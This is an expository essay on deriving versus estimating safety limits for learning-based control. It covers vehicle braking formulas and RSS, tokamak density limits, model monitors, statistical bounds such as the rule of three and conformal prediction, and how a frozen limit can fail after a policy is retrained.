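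The engineer could always assume a deceleration of 4 m/s², which would be safe in the rain. But on dry days, a vehicle 40 m from the wall would be limited to 17.9 m/s, although 21.9 m/s would be safe. The limit would still fail on ice, where braking might reach only 1 m/s² and the vehicle would need 200 m to stop from 20 m/s. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) calls this an inevitable trade-off between risk and conservativeness.

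### Road rules with measured numbers inside

The braking figure in the formula comes from measurement or assumption, so the derived limit has an estimate inside it.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars, shows how much can depend on such estimates. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at the company Mobileye because they thought that test mileage alone could not establish safety. As *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) summarises the rules, a car that is far enough behind the car in front may accelerate or brake as it likes. A car that is too close must carry out a prescribed response within a fixed reaction time. The required distance is

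d = v_r·ρ + ½·A·ρ² + (v_r + A·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and A is the highest acceleration it might have during that time. The rear car can count on braking at b or better, and the front car brakes at B at most.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, A = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The required distance is 22 m. The same derivation gives 40 m if b is actually 4 m/s², and 27 m if b is 6 m/s² but the front car can brake at 10 m/s².

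*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes what these numbers depend on. For the rear car, the factors include brake wear, overheated or wet brakes, tyre tread, tyre pressure and temperature. A downhill slope of 10% reduces the available braking by about 1 m/s², and a tight bend uses grip that the car would need to stop. The front car's braking is even harder to predict, because the rear car can't inspect it. Most cars aren't designed to brake at more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some tyre materials grip better than that, so a rigorous proof can't use a ceiling on B without a rule about which tyres people may fit.

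Koopman and colleagues also found an error in the formula itself, partly by simulating it, and corrected it. The formula compares the places where the two cars come to rest, but the cars can collide before then. Suppose both are doing 20 m/s, the rear car responds after 0.5 s without accelerating and brakes at 8 m/s², and the front car brakes at only 4 m/s². The rear car would stop well short of the front car's resting place, so the formula requires no gap. But the front car slows down first, and the rear car gains 0.5 m on it during the response time and another 0.5 m before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of 1 m. The error here is small, but it came from the derivation rather than from a measurement, so the derivation of a limit needs checking too.

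The parameter values in use are partly a matter of choice. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares several models of how a car should react to danger. One follows a United Nations regulation and brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 s, while another reaches 7.59 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted developers to settle RSS's values in discussion with regulators. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated* (2020) describes these parameters as assumptions about other drivers that set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

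Other researchers want the car to estimate the values as it drives. *VLM-CASE* (2026) starts from Koopman and colleagues' observation that parameters fixed at design time are either unsafe or too cautious. It proposes adapting the limit to the surroundings with a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text. In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022), a learned component estimates the road friction under the car in front, and RSS's formula turns that estimate into a distance. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) treats friction as unknown and updates both its best estimate and the uncertainty of that estimate with each measurement.

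*SafeCast* (2025) infers braking and acceleration limits from the recorded movements of other vehicles. This seems riskier because ordinary traffic contains little emergency braking, so the hardest braking recorded may be well below what a car can do. If the estimated braking limit is too low, the required distance will be too short.

All of these systems use a learned estimate inside a derived formula, but I think the derivation still adds something.

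An engineer who doubts a required distance of 22 m can see what braking the formula assumes, measure the brakes, and correct the formula for every speed. A boundary fitted directly to crashes and near misses combines the effects of friction, slope and driving habits, so it is harder to tell which has changed.

### A density limit that came from data

In RSS, physics supplies the formula and measurements supply the numbers. In fusion research, a widely used limit that looks like physics came from measurements altogether. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Operators want the plasma dense, because fusion power rises with the square of the density. Above some density, however, the edge of the plasma suddenly cools, and the plasma either loses much of its heat or becomes unstable and collapses. The usual estimate of where this happens is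 the Greenwald limit:

n_G = I/(πr²)

I is the current through the plasma in millions of amperes, r is the radius of its cross-section in metres, and n_G is the limit in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre. For a current of 1 million amperes and a radius of 0.5 m, the limit is about 1.27.

*First-principles density limit scaling in tokamaks based on edge turbulent transport* (2022) describes this formula as a purely empirical law from 1988, not one derived from plasma physics. Greenwald reports in *Density Limits in Toroidal Plasmas* that reversed field pinches, another type of doughnut-shaped machine, follow essentially the same scaling, but stellarators, a third type, follow a different one and reach somewhat higher densities.

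Tokamaks can also exceed the Greenwald limit. *Operation above the Greenwald density limit in high performance DIII-D negative triangularity* (2025) reports average densities of nearly twice the limit in DIII-D, an American tokamak, using an unusually shaped plasma. The density at the plasma's edge stayed slightly below the limit while the core density rose, which suggests that the formula constrains the wrong quantity. World Nuclear News' *Chinese tokamak achieves progress in high-density operation* reports densities of 1.3 to 1.65 times the limit in EAST, a tokamak in China.

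Maris, Rea and colleagues (2026), in *Collisionality scaling of the tokamak density limit*, looked for a better boundary in records from five tokamaks, covering 325 discharges (single runs of a machine) that reached the density limit and 4,359 that stayed stable. A program searched for the combination of measurements at the plasma's edge that best separated the two groups. It first selected collisionality, a measure of how often particles collide, which alone predicted the limit about as well as Greenwald's formula. Adding the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure improved the prediction markedly. A third variable, which describes how the magnetic field lines wind around the doughnut-shaped plasma, helped slightly, and more variables didn't help.

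Theorists had already predicted that turbulence would carry heat out of the edge much faster once the product of these three quantities passed a threshold. Maris and colleagues tested the plain product and found it as accurate as the best fitted formula. When set to catch 95% of density limits, an alarm based on the product raised false alarms in 16.6% of stable discharges, compared with 27.0% for Greenwald's formula. At 90%, the figures were 8.6% and 22.2%. The theory predicted a threshold between about 0.02 and 0.2, and the density limits occurred within that range, but the range is tenfold, so this is a weak test of the theory.

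The new boundary also helps explain why Greenwald's formula works as well as it does. When rearranged, the boundary's formula contains the Greenwald limit multiplied by the square root of the edge temperature, along with some factors for size and shape. A limit that leaves out edge temperature therefore works only while that temperature doesn't vary much, as with friction in the braking formula.

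The error rates depend heavily on which discharges the researchers include. In the first version of *Correlation of the L-mode density limit with edge collisionality* (Maris, Rea and colleagues, 2024), Greenwald's formula raised false alarms in about 46% of stable test discharges from five tokamaks. In the revised version, its false alarm rate was 13.4% on discharges with edge measurements from four tokamaks, and a boundary fitted to collisionality and pressure reduced the rate to 2.3%. All these comparisons, including the one that gave 27.0%, used the same Greenwald formula and the same detection rate of 95%. The 2024 work covered only plasmas in the "low" confinement mode, and the 2026 work added the "high" mode, where misclassification remains more common. An engineer therefore can't take any of these percentages as the error rate on a new machine.

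The choice of boundary matters a great deal for ITER, the large tokamak under construction in France. Its planned density is 0.85 of the Greenwald limit, and existing tokamaks have hit density limits at similar fractions. Under the newer boundary, ITER would be far from the limit because its edge would be hot. Maris and colleagues advise caution about extrapolating this far, but the newer boundary's agreement with theory is a better reason to trust it than the fit alone. They also reported in a conference talk that real-time feedback based on fitted boundaries kept DIII-D away from the density limit.

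### Detecting that the model is wrong

Some researchers who favour derived limits have built systems to detect errors in the model. Fulton and Platzer's method, justified speculative control, uses a model monitor to compare each observed movement with the equations in the proof. The learner may choose only verified actions while the last movement fits the model, but may choose any action when it doesn't.

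There is an argument for lifting the restrictions when the machine is in danger. The proof no longer guarantees that the verified actions are safe, and the action that would save the machine may not be among them. In a variant, the learner also earns a reward for returning to conditions that the model describes.

Fulton and Platzer tested this on the simulated car following another, with a 5% chance at each step that the gap would suddenly shrink by 2 units. After 100,000 training steps, the controller trained with the monitors crashed from 5 of 12,848 starting states, while an ordinarily trained one crashed from 10,561. This is good evidence that a proof about a slightly wrong model can still be very useful. When they raised the chance of a perturbation from 5% to 50%, crashes rose from 3 to 41 with the basic method and from 2 to 34 with the variant. The differences between the two methods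 are small enough that they could be due to chance. No theorem covers what the learner does once the model has failed.

A more basic problem is that the monitor can't detect the wet road until the vehicle brakes, because a coasting vehicle moves in the same way on wet and dry roads. With a dry-road limit, the filter may not make the vehicle brake until it is about 35 m from the wall. A tenth of a second later, the speed is 19.6 m/s instead of the predicted 19.4, and the monitor detects the error. By then the vehicle is about 33 m from the wall and needs 48 m to stop.

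### Keeping several models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) addresses the risk that a model is wrong by starting with several candidate models, each with its own proof. The learner may take an action only if it is safe under every remaining candidate. After each step, the program discards the candidates that don't fit what happened.

Suppose the candidate values for the vehicle's braking deceleration are a = 4 and a = 6 m/s². At a distance of 60 m and a speed of 20 m/s, the vehicle must obey the wet-road limit of 50 m, but it has room to test the brakes by applying them fully for a tenth of a second. If its speed falls to 19.4 m/s, the program discards a = 4 and applies the dry-road limit from then on. If its speed falls to 19.6 m/s, the program discards a = 6 and the wet-road limit stays in force. The test requires a speed measurement accurate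 to better than 0.1 m/s, but it identifies the road condition while the vehicle still has room to stop.

An active version of the method deliberately runs such tests. Fulton and Platzer proved that the program eventually discards a given wrong model with probability 1 if every state offers a safe action that would show the model to be wrong. Their main theorem is that the machine stays safe throughout if one of the candidate models is accurate.

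Engineers can produce the candidate models with what Fulton and Platzer call verification-preserving model updates. Each update changes the equations, the test for safe actions and the proof together, so the new model comes with a valid proof. One update inserts measured values for unknown parameters, another adds a term for disturbances, and another turns a stationary obstacle into a moving one. For some simple systems, an update can learn the equations from data.

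In another simulated cruise-control test, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and changed between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no crashes, compared with 204 for justified speculative control. It also earned more reward, so the extra safety did not come from driving more timidly. However, the test favoured the method because the designers knew what kind of error to expect and built it into the candidates.

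If the real road allows only 3 m/s² of braking, neither candidate is right. The brake test would refute both, but a vehicle 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s could no longer stop in time, because it needs 66.7 m to stop. The proof also assumes that the accurate model stays accurate. If the vehicle discards a = 4 on a dry road and then drives into rain, it no longer has the model it needs. Fulton and Platzer restore all the candidates when the machine moves on to a new subtask. An engineer could do the same at regular intervals, but this would require more caution and more brake tests.

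Koopman and colleagues propose a similar remedy for RSS. They divide driving conditions into many small regions, such as a flat dry road or an icy hill, and use a separate limit in each. Within each region, the limit is proved for the worst case, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the right region. They avoid putting probabilities into the formula, and say that treating a probable worst case as certain "simply buries the problem". They consider conditions that change during an emergency stop especially difficult.

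### Updating the error bound

Fisac and colleagues don't require a list of candidates. They start with a rough model and an unknown error d(x), which may differ from state to state. For a small quadrotor moving up and down, the model predicts the vertical acceleration from the thrust and gravity, and d(x) is whatever acceleration it fails to predict. The system measures this error in flight and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an expected value m(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every state, including those it hasn't visited. It then assumes that

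m(x) − 1.96·σ(x) ≤ d(x) ≤ m(x) + 1.96·σ(x)

which is a 95% interval. A Hamilton-Jacobi calculation finds the states from which the quadrotor can stay between the floor and the ceiling even if the error always takes the worst value in this range. Where data is scarce, σ(x) is large and the limit is cautious.

Repeating the calculation took about two seconds, so the system also needs a quicker check between updates. This check uses new measurements to revise the probability that the error at the present state lies within the bound. If that probability falls below a threshold, the safety controller takes over, even if the system is well inside the calculated limit. It hands control back when the probability recovers.

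This can work because the model doesn't have to be right everywhere. Fisac and colleagues proved that the machine stays safe if the bound holds along a single level of the value function V between its present state and the edge of the safe set. For instance, if the model is wrong near the floor but right everywhere on such a level higher up, the safety controller can keep the quadrotor from sinking past that level. The researchers could not calculate the probability that the bound holds along a whole level quickly enough in flight, so their experiments checked the bound only at the present state, which gives no guarantee about the whole flight.

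The first experiment used a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s² and a policy with all its weights at zero. The quadrotor dropped from mid-air, but the safety controller applied full thrust before the quadrotor reached the floor, and within about a minute it was roughly following the intended path.

In the next experiment, the system could update the bound using flight data. The first update, after 10 seconds of flight, made the limit worse because it was too permissive. The measured errors soon came close to the edge of the bound, and the safety controller stepped in several times to keep the quadrotor away from the ground. With 20 seconds of data, the system calculated a limit between the two earlier ones, and these interventions stopped. The quick check had protected the quadrotor until the limit improved.

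In the last experiment, the researchers switched on a fan that the model didn't include. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With it, the quadrotor detected the airflow and stayed out of the affected area for the rest of the flight.

These real flights are stronger evidence than the cruise-control simulations, but the safety problem had only two variables. The 95% also applies to each state separately, so the chance that the bound holds at all of them at once may be much lower. The fan was also easier to handle than a wet road discovered at 33 m, where the vehicle has nowhere to retreat. The fan's effect grew gradually as the quadrotor descended, and the quadrotor could move back up into air that the model described well.

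### Evidence that would settle it

For a particular machine, the dispute is about a few quantities in the formula, which engineers can measure under the worst conditions in which the machine will operate. For the vehicle, those conditions are full braking with worn tyres and a heavy load on a wet downhill road. A single stop at 3.5 m/s² refutes a limit that assumes a deceleration of at least 4 m/s². If the limit passes such tests and the vehicle stays within the conditions they covered, engineers have good reason to trust the limit, even at speeds they didn't test.

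Engineers can also record how often the machine's movements fall outside the predicted range. The records have to come from manoeuvres that test the relevant assumption. Engineers can learn a good deal about the strongest braking available from a few hundred hard stops on varied roads, but almost nothing from a million kilometres of gentle driving.

If the machine relies on detecting model errors, the important measurement is how much room it has left when it detects one. Engineers can measure this by changing the conditions without warning the machine, as Fisac and colleagues did with the fan. At 20 m/s, a vehicle that may meet a wet road has to detect the wet surface more than 50 m from the wall. If it can't, it has to use the wet-road limit from the start.

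Researchers can test a limit fitted to several machines by leaving one machine out, fitting the limit to the others and checking how well it predicts the one they left out. ITER will eventually provide a test of this kind. Stable operation above the Greenwald density with a hot edge would be strong evidence for the newer boundary, while a density limit at 0.85 with the edge as hot as planned would be strong evidence against it.

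## How much data does an estimated limit need?

If a vehicle with an estimated limit approaches the wall 1,000 times and stops in time on every approach, engineers can rule out a high failure rate. But they can't tell whether the limit is perfect or fails once in 2,000 approaches.

### What a record without failures establishes

Suppose that each approach fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n approaches without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, the chance of 1,000 clean approaches would be about 0.00004, so a failure rate of 1% is not credible. The usual convention is to reject every value of p that would have given a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

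(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a controller flies n approaches without a failure, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 3/n. After 1,000 clean approaches, that limit is 0.3%. The 3 becomes 4.7 if the record contains one failure and 6.3 if it contains two.

A common requirement for critical equipment in civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years.

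Littlewood and Strigini (1993) centred their argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* on this gap between requirements and feasible tests. They didn't think the requirement was excessive, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years it still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many systems that could cause one.

They preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what an observer believes before the test. For an observer who starts with no opinion, the chance that a system with t₀ clean hours will run for another t hours without failing is

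t₀/(t₀ + t)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To have an even chance of running another 10⁹ hours, it must first run for 10⁹ hours without a failure. An observer can reach a strong conclusion from a short test only by starting with a strong belief. For example, someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million must essentially believe that before the test begins.

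Repairing each fault as it appears helps less and less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units. Nearly twelve times as much testing therefore increased the mean time to failure less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain cause failures less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Engineers who refit a learned limit after every crash should expect the same pattern.

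### A quarter of a billion miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the calculation to self-driving cars. The US crash death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

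However, the time needed depends heavily on the size of the fleet. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in six weeks. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports over 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. But 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died in a crash over that distance. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

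Estimating the rate of more frequent failures takes much less data. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to match that rate. On Waymo's own figures, its cars had 55 (95%) fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. Even allowing for chance, a fleet that had 3 probably has a true average below 8, so any serious doubt is more about the choice of benchmark than the amount of data. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

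The amount of data needed depends mainly on how rare the failures have to be. A company can learn how often its vehicles crash from a trial in a few cities, but deaths are much rarer, so it can learn their rate only after wide deployment.

### The scenario approach

Engineers use the rule of three to check a limit that is already finished. The scenario approach gives a guarantee for a limit that they fit to the same data the guarantee is based on. They choose a few numbers to get the most permissive limit that would still have been adequate in every recorded run.

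For the vehicle, engineers could record 999 full stops in varied conditions and choose the smallest k that makes the limit d ≥ k·v² sufficient for all of them. The worst stop, the one that needs the largest k, determines this value. A new stop breaks the limit only if it is worse than all 999. Each of the 1,000 stops is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance of this is at most 1 in 1,000.

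O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, give the general result. If engineers fit q numbers to n independent runs and discard r of the runs as outliers, following a set procedure, the chance that a new run breaks the limit is on average at most

(q + r)/(n + 1)

Adding a second number to the vehicle's limit, to allow for a delay before braking, raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.2%. Keeping one number but discarding the four worst stops raises it to 0.5%. These bounds are averages over all the data sets that the engineers might have collected. At 95% confidence for the data set they actually have, the bound with one number and no discarded stops is 0.3%, as in the rule of three.

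The theory requires the constraints to be convex, meaning roughly that any mixture of two acceptable settings is also acceptable. The constraints on a neural network's weights aren't convex. Even if they were, fitting 10,000 weights with an average error of 0.1% would take about 10 million runs.

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, avoid this by training the network first and then applying the theory to a single threshold. Their network approximates the Hamilton-Jacobi value function for three cars that must not collide, a problem with nine variables and so too large for a grid. They draw random states from the set that the network classifies as safe, simulate what happens from each one under the learned safety controller, and count the collisions. If k of N states lead to a collision, the unsafe share of the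 set is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, when

sum over i from 0 to k of [ C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ] ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i states out of N. With no collisions and β = 0.05, this is the rule of three again. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 states led to a collision, which gives 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set is safe.

Tolerating a few sampled collisions can make the limit much less restrictive. Lin and Bansal certified a set with no sampled collisions as 99.999% safe, but by accepting 99.974%, they could certify a set about 45% larger.

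Nobody could run 3.7 million such trials with real cars. Simulation makes that number manageable, but the result then applies to simulated cars. Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They observed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test equipment could be trusted.

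### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a safety margin to the output of any predictor, regardless of how the predictor works. Suppose a network predicts the vehicle's stopping distance. The engineers carry out 99 new stops, called calibration runs, and record how much the real distance exceeded the prediction each time, then sort these 99 errors from smallest to largest.

If they will accept a 5% chance that the margin is too small, they use the 95th error in the list as the margin. If that error is 3 m, the filter adds 3 m to every prediction. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the 95th is at most 5%. This holds however accurate the network is, although a less accurate network needs a larger margin.

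In general, with n calibration runs and an acceptable error rate δ, the engineers use the error in place

(1 − δ)·(n + 1), rounded up

For a 1% error rate, this is the 99th error, the largest on the list. For 0.5%, it would be the 100th, but the list has only 99. The method then sets the margin to infinity, so the vehicle could not approach any wall. The method therefore can't certify an error rate below 1/(n + 1) from n calibration runs, and certifying a rate of one in 10⁹ takes at least 999,999,999 runs.

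Engineers can't reduce this number by switching to the scenario approach. Lin and Bansal proved that the usual form of conformal prediction is a special case of that approach, and O'Sullivan and colleagues derived standard results of each method from the other. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends the connection to procedures that discard samples while designing a controller, but describes this contribution as mainly interpretive.

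### An average over the conditions sampled

In conformal prediction, the 5% is an average over all the sets of calibration runs the engineers might have drawn, so the true error rate for a particular set can be higher. With 99 runs and a margin set at the 95th smallest error, the true error rate will be 9% or more for about one calibration set in twenty. Engineers who want confidence in the error rate for their own set have to choose a larger margin or collect more runs.

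The percentage is also an average over states and conditions. Suppose that 1% of approaches take place in the rain and that the limit is too short in every one of them. The failure rate is then 1%, and a stated bound of "at most 1%" is correct. But on a rainy day the vehicle hits the wall every time. If it moves to a city where 30% of approaches are wet, its failure rate rises to 30%, which could not be predicted from the original calculation.

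Lin and Bansal's figure has the same limitation. They sampled states at random from the learned safe set, but a policy doesn't visit states at random. If the 0.02% of states that lead to collisions lie on a high-reward shortcut, a policy trained to maximize reward may pass through them on every trip. The guarantee also applies only to the limit and controller that the engineers tested, so further training of either can invalidate it.

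With a derived limit, a change in how often the machine visits each state makes no difference to the proof.

### Data from the wrong actions

The sampled conditions can differ from the real ones even when the task hasn't changed. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found such a mismatch in the usual way of training safety critics. The critic is trained alongside a safety policy that is trained only to avoid failure, so the data consists mostly of that policy's cautious actions. In the example of the open bag of sweets, the safety policy may never grasp the bag. But when the arm is doing its task, the filter uses the critic to evaluate actions such as dragging or lifting the bag, which rarely appear in the training data.

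To fix this, the team took half of the critic's training data from the safety policy and half from a policy that performs the task. They tested the change by having a real arm grip the bag by its closed end and try to lift it diagonally. With the critic trained without task actions, the arm moved erratically and sweets spilled in 20% of trials. With the critic trained on the mixed data, the arm spilled sweets less often and slid the bag along the table instead of lifting it.

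They then put the improved filter behind a policy that had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations. Without a filter, the policy spilled sweets in 62% of 60 trials. With the improved filter, it never spilled any and completed 80% of its lifts. A filter that simply switched to the safety policy also prevented every spill, but completed only 38% of lifts. By the rule of three, 60 trials without a spill show that the true spill rate is below about 5%, and only for the three starting positions tested. The training also assumed that the task policy did not change.

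A modest change in the data fixed most of the problem, which is encouraging for estimation, but the team had to know which policy the filter would serve. Tan and colleagues found a more general way to widen coverage. They started the training runs from more varied states, which enlarged the safe set that their value function learned. Neither the task score nor the prediction error that the training minimises distinguished good limits from bad ones, so engineers have to test coverage separately.

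### Eight algorithms and nine unseen patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when a controller is used on a simulated person with diabetes who differs from the one in the records. The controller recommends insulin doses and meals. The main measure is time in range, the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Glucose below that range can quickly cause serious harm.

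The researchers trained policies with eight algorithms designed to respect safety constraints. Each policy learned from one patient and was tested on nine others, whose insulin sensitivity and absorption rate differed in ways the policy could not observe. The targets were a time in range above 80% and a score below 5 on a standard risk index. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average for the training patients, but none did for the unseen patients. Those seven lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range, while the eighth performed badly on all patients.

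The failure is not surprising, because each policy was trained on data from one person. Even if the data covers many simulated days, it is a sample of one when used as evidence about patients. With a single calibration patient, conformal prediction can't certify an error rate below one half. The size of a data set can be misleading because the strength of the evidence depends on the number of independent patients, roads or machines in it.

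Kwon and colleagues then added a filter that uses a learned model of how glucose changes. The model consists of several components, and the filter finds the mixture of them that best fits the current patient's own recent readings. For each likely action, it predicts the patient's glucose and makes the action less probable if the prediction falls below 80 mg/dL, which leaves a margin of 10 above the clinical limit. The table shows the gain in time in range, in percentage points, for two well-established algorithms:

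| Patients | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes, insulin pump | 4.70 | 8.05 |
| Type 2 diabetes, insulin pump | 13.54 | 14.15 |
| Type 2 diabetes, no pump | 5.17 | 4.46 |

For type 2 patients with a pump, the filter raised the time in range to 95% with CPO and 93% with PPO-Lag. The study therefore shows both the value and the risk of estimating limits. The limits that the policies learned in training did not carry over to new patients, but a filter that kept estimating from each new patient's data recovered much of the loss without equations derived for that patient. A filter with fixed, hand-written thresholds often did worse than no filter. It corrected high glucose so strongly that glucose then fell too low, which triggered a recommendation to eat. Those thresholds were rules of thumb, so their failure is not evidence against limits derived from a model of the patient.

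The learned filter hardly helped the worst policy, because it can only reweight the actions that a policy proposes. When no pump was used, glucose levels under PPO-Lag became more variable with the filter. The filter also stops checking predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, a range that includes the clinical limit of 70, because small errors there caused it to overreact.

Kwon and colleagues prove that if the model overestimates glucose by more than the margin with probability at most α, then an action that passes the check leads to low glucose with probability at most α. But α has to come from data, which may not exist yet for a new patient. They acknowledge that an unannounced meal or sudden stress could invalidate the predictions. All of their patients were simulated.

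### A derived limit needs tests too

Defenders of estimation can reply that the rule of three also applies to derived limits. A derived limit for the vehicle assumes that its brakes always achieve some minimum deceleration, such as 4 m/s². If 1,000 stops in varied conditions all reach that figure, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of stops under those conditions fall short, and the proof can't lower that bound.

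Hunt and colleagues object to purely statistical guarantees, but they concede that there is no compelling evidence that their own assumed bound on detection errors covers all the ways object detectors fail.

Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the formal description in a proof may not match the real product, and they gave a formula that applies to any method with a perfect record. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is

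(n + 1)/(n + 2)

If ten limits derived by the same method have all held in service, the chance that the eleventh will hold is 11/12, or about 92%. That is far from one failure in 10⁹ hours. In 2011, researchers complained that nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

The reply is correct, but a derived limit is still easier to test. Engineers can test its few physical quantities under the worst conditions, and brakes that pass there will almost certainly pass in milder ones. Littlewood and Strigini note that this reasoning requires a known source of stress and a system that responds to it smoothly, and that software usually meets neither condition. It is much less clear how to overload a safety critic, since it may make mistakes in states that don't look especially demanding.

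Physics also supplies the strong starting belief needed for a short test. Long before testing this vehicle, engineers had good reason to believe that stopping distance grows with the square of speed, but they have no similar basis for predicting the output of a newly trained network. This advantage disappears where the physics is poorly known, as with the bag of sweets.

### How much would be enough

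For many uses, the required failure rate determines whether data alone can justify an estimated limit. If one spill in 100 lifts is acceptable, 300 lifts without a spill under realistic conditions are enough. If the requirement is one failure in 10⁹ hours, engineers can't feasibly collect enough data, so they have to rely partly on an argument about why the machine is safe. A derivation is the most explicit such argument, though its premises need evidence too.

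The main dispute is over the requirements in between. The most useful experiment would give two teams the same number of real tests, one to fit a boundary and the other to measure the quantities in a formula. A third party would then test both limits in conditions neither team had seen, such as different roads, loads and weather, and count the failures and needless interventions.

Such tests have to hold out whole units, which for the diabetes filter are patients. Showing with 95% confidence that the filter fails at most 1% of patients would take about 300 unseen patients without a failure. Nine unseen patients without a failure would show only that it fails at most 28% of patients, however many days of data each one provided.

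## Why an estimated limit can move when training continues

Suppose that 1,000 approaches without a failure have shown that the vehicle's estimated limit fails at most 0.3% of the time. The engineers then train the policy for another week. All 1,000 approaches used the old policy, so they provide little evidence about how well the limit works with the new one.

Engineers can freeze the limit or keep fitting it to new data. If they freeze it, it may wrongly permit dangerous actions from the new policy. If they keep fitting it, it can adapt to the new policy, but the new data can also make it worse.

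### A frozen limit and a retrained policy

As Massiani and colleagues showed with the hovership, an estimated limit can be badly wrong overall and still protect one particular policy. Which errors matter depends on the critical set. For a state s in the viability kernel, let π(s) be the action that the policy proposes, and a*(s) the safe action closest to it. The critical set consists of all pairs (s, a) in which a is fatal and

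|a − π(s)| ≤ |a*(s) − π(s)|

A filter that picks the permitted action closest to the proposal behaves as it would with a perfect limit if and only if its actual limit permits a*(s) and excludes the critical set at every state s in the kernel.

If the limit permits a critical action, the filter may pick it, because that action is at least as close to the proposal as a*(s). If the limit excludes all critical actions, the filter still has a*(s) available, so whatever it picks is at least as close to the proposal as a*(s). The limit permits no fatal action that close, so the choice is safe.

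Suppose a vehicle is 40 m from a wall and moving at 20 m/s. Its controller chooses one braking rate of up to 6 m/s² and holds it until the vehicle stops. Stopping within 40 m takes at least 20²/(2·40) = 5 m/s², so every lower rate is fatal. If the policy outputs 4.5 m/s², the closest safe rate is 5 m/s², which is 0.5 m/s² away. The critical set at this state is therefore every rate from 4 m/s² up to, but not including, 5 m/s².

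Now suppose the estimated limit permits rates from 0 to 3.9 and from 5 to 6. This limit is badly wrong, because it permits most of the fatal rates. But 3.9 is 0.6 away from the proposal and 5 is 0.5 away, so the filter picks 5 and the vehicle stops just in time.

The engineers then retrain the policy, perhaps to give passengers a smoother ride, and it proposes 3. The limit permits 3, so the filter lets it through. The vehicle would need 66.7 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 12.6 m/s. The limit hasn't changed, but the critical set now runs from 1 to 5.

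A much smaller change would also have caused a crash. The filter turns any proposal between 3.9 and 4.45, the midpoint between 3.9 and 5, into 3.9. If retraining moves the proposal from 4.5 to 4.4, the filter makes it worse by lowering it to 3.9, and the vehicle needs 51.3 m to stop. To allow for a shift in the proposal, the engineers would have to exclude a further range of fatal rates twice as wide as the shift. For a shift of 0.5, the limit would have to exclude everything from 3 up to 5.

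A limit that excludes every fatal action protects any policy, but it takes more data to learn. Massiani and colleagues leave open how much data is needed when the policy keeps changing.

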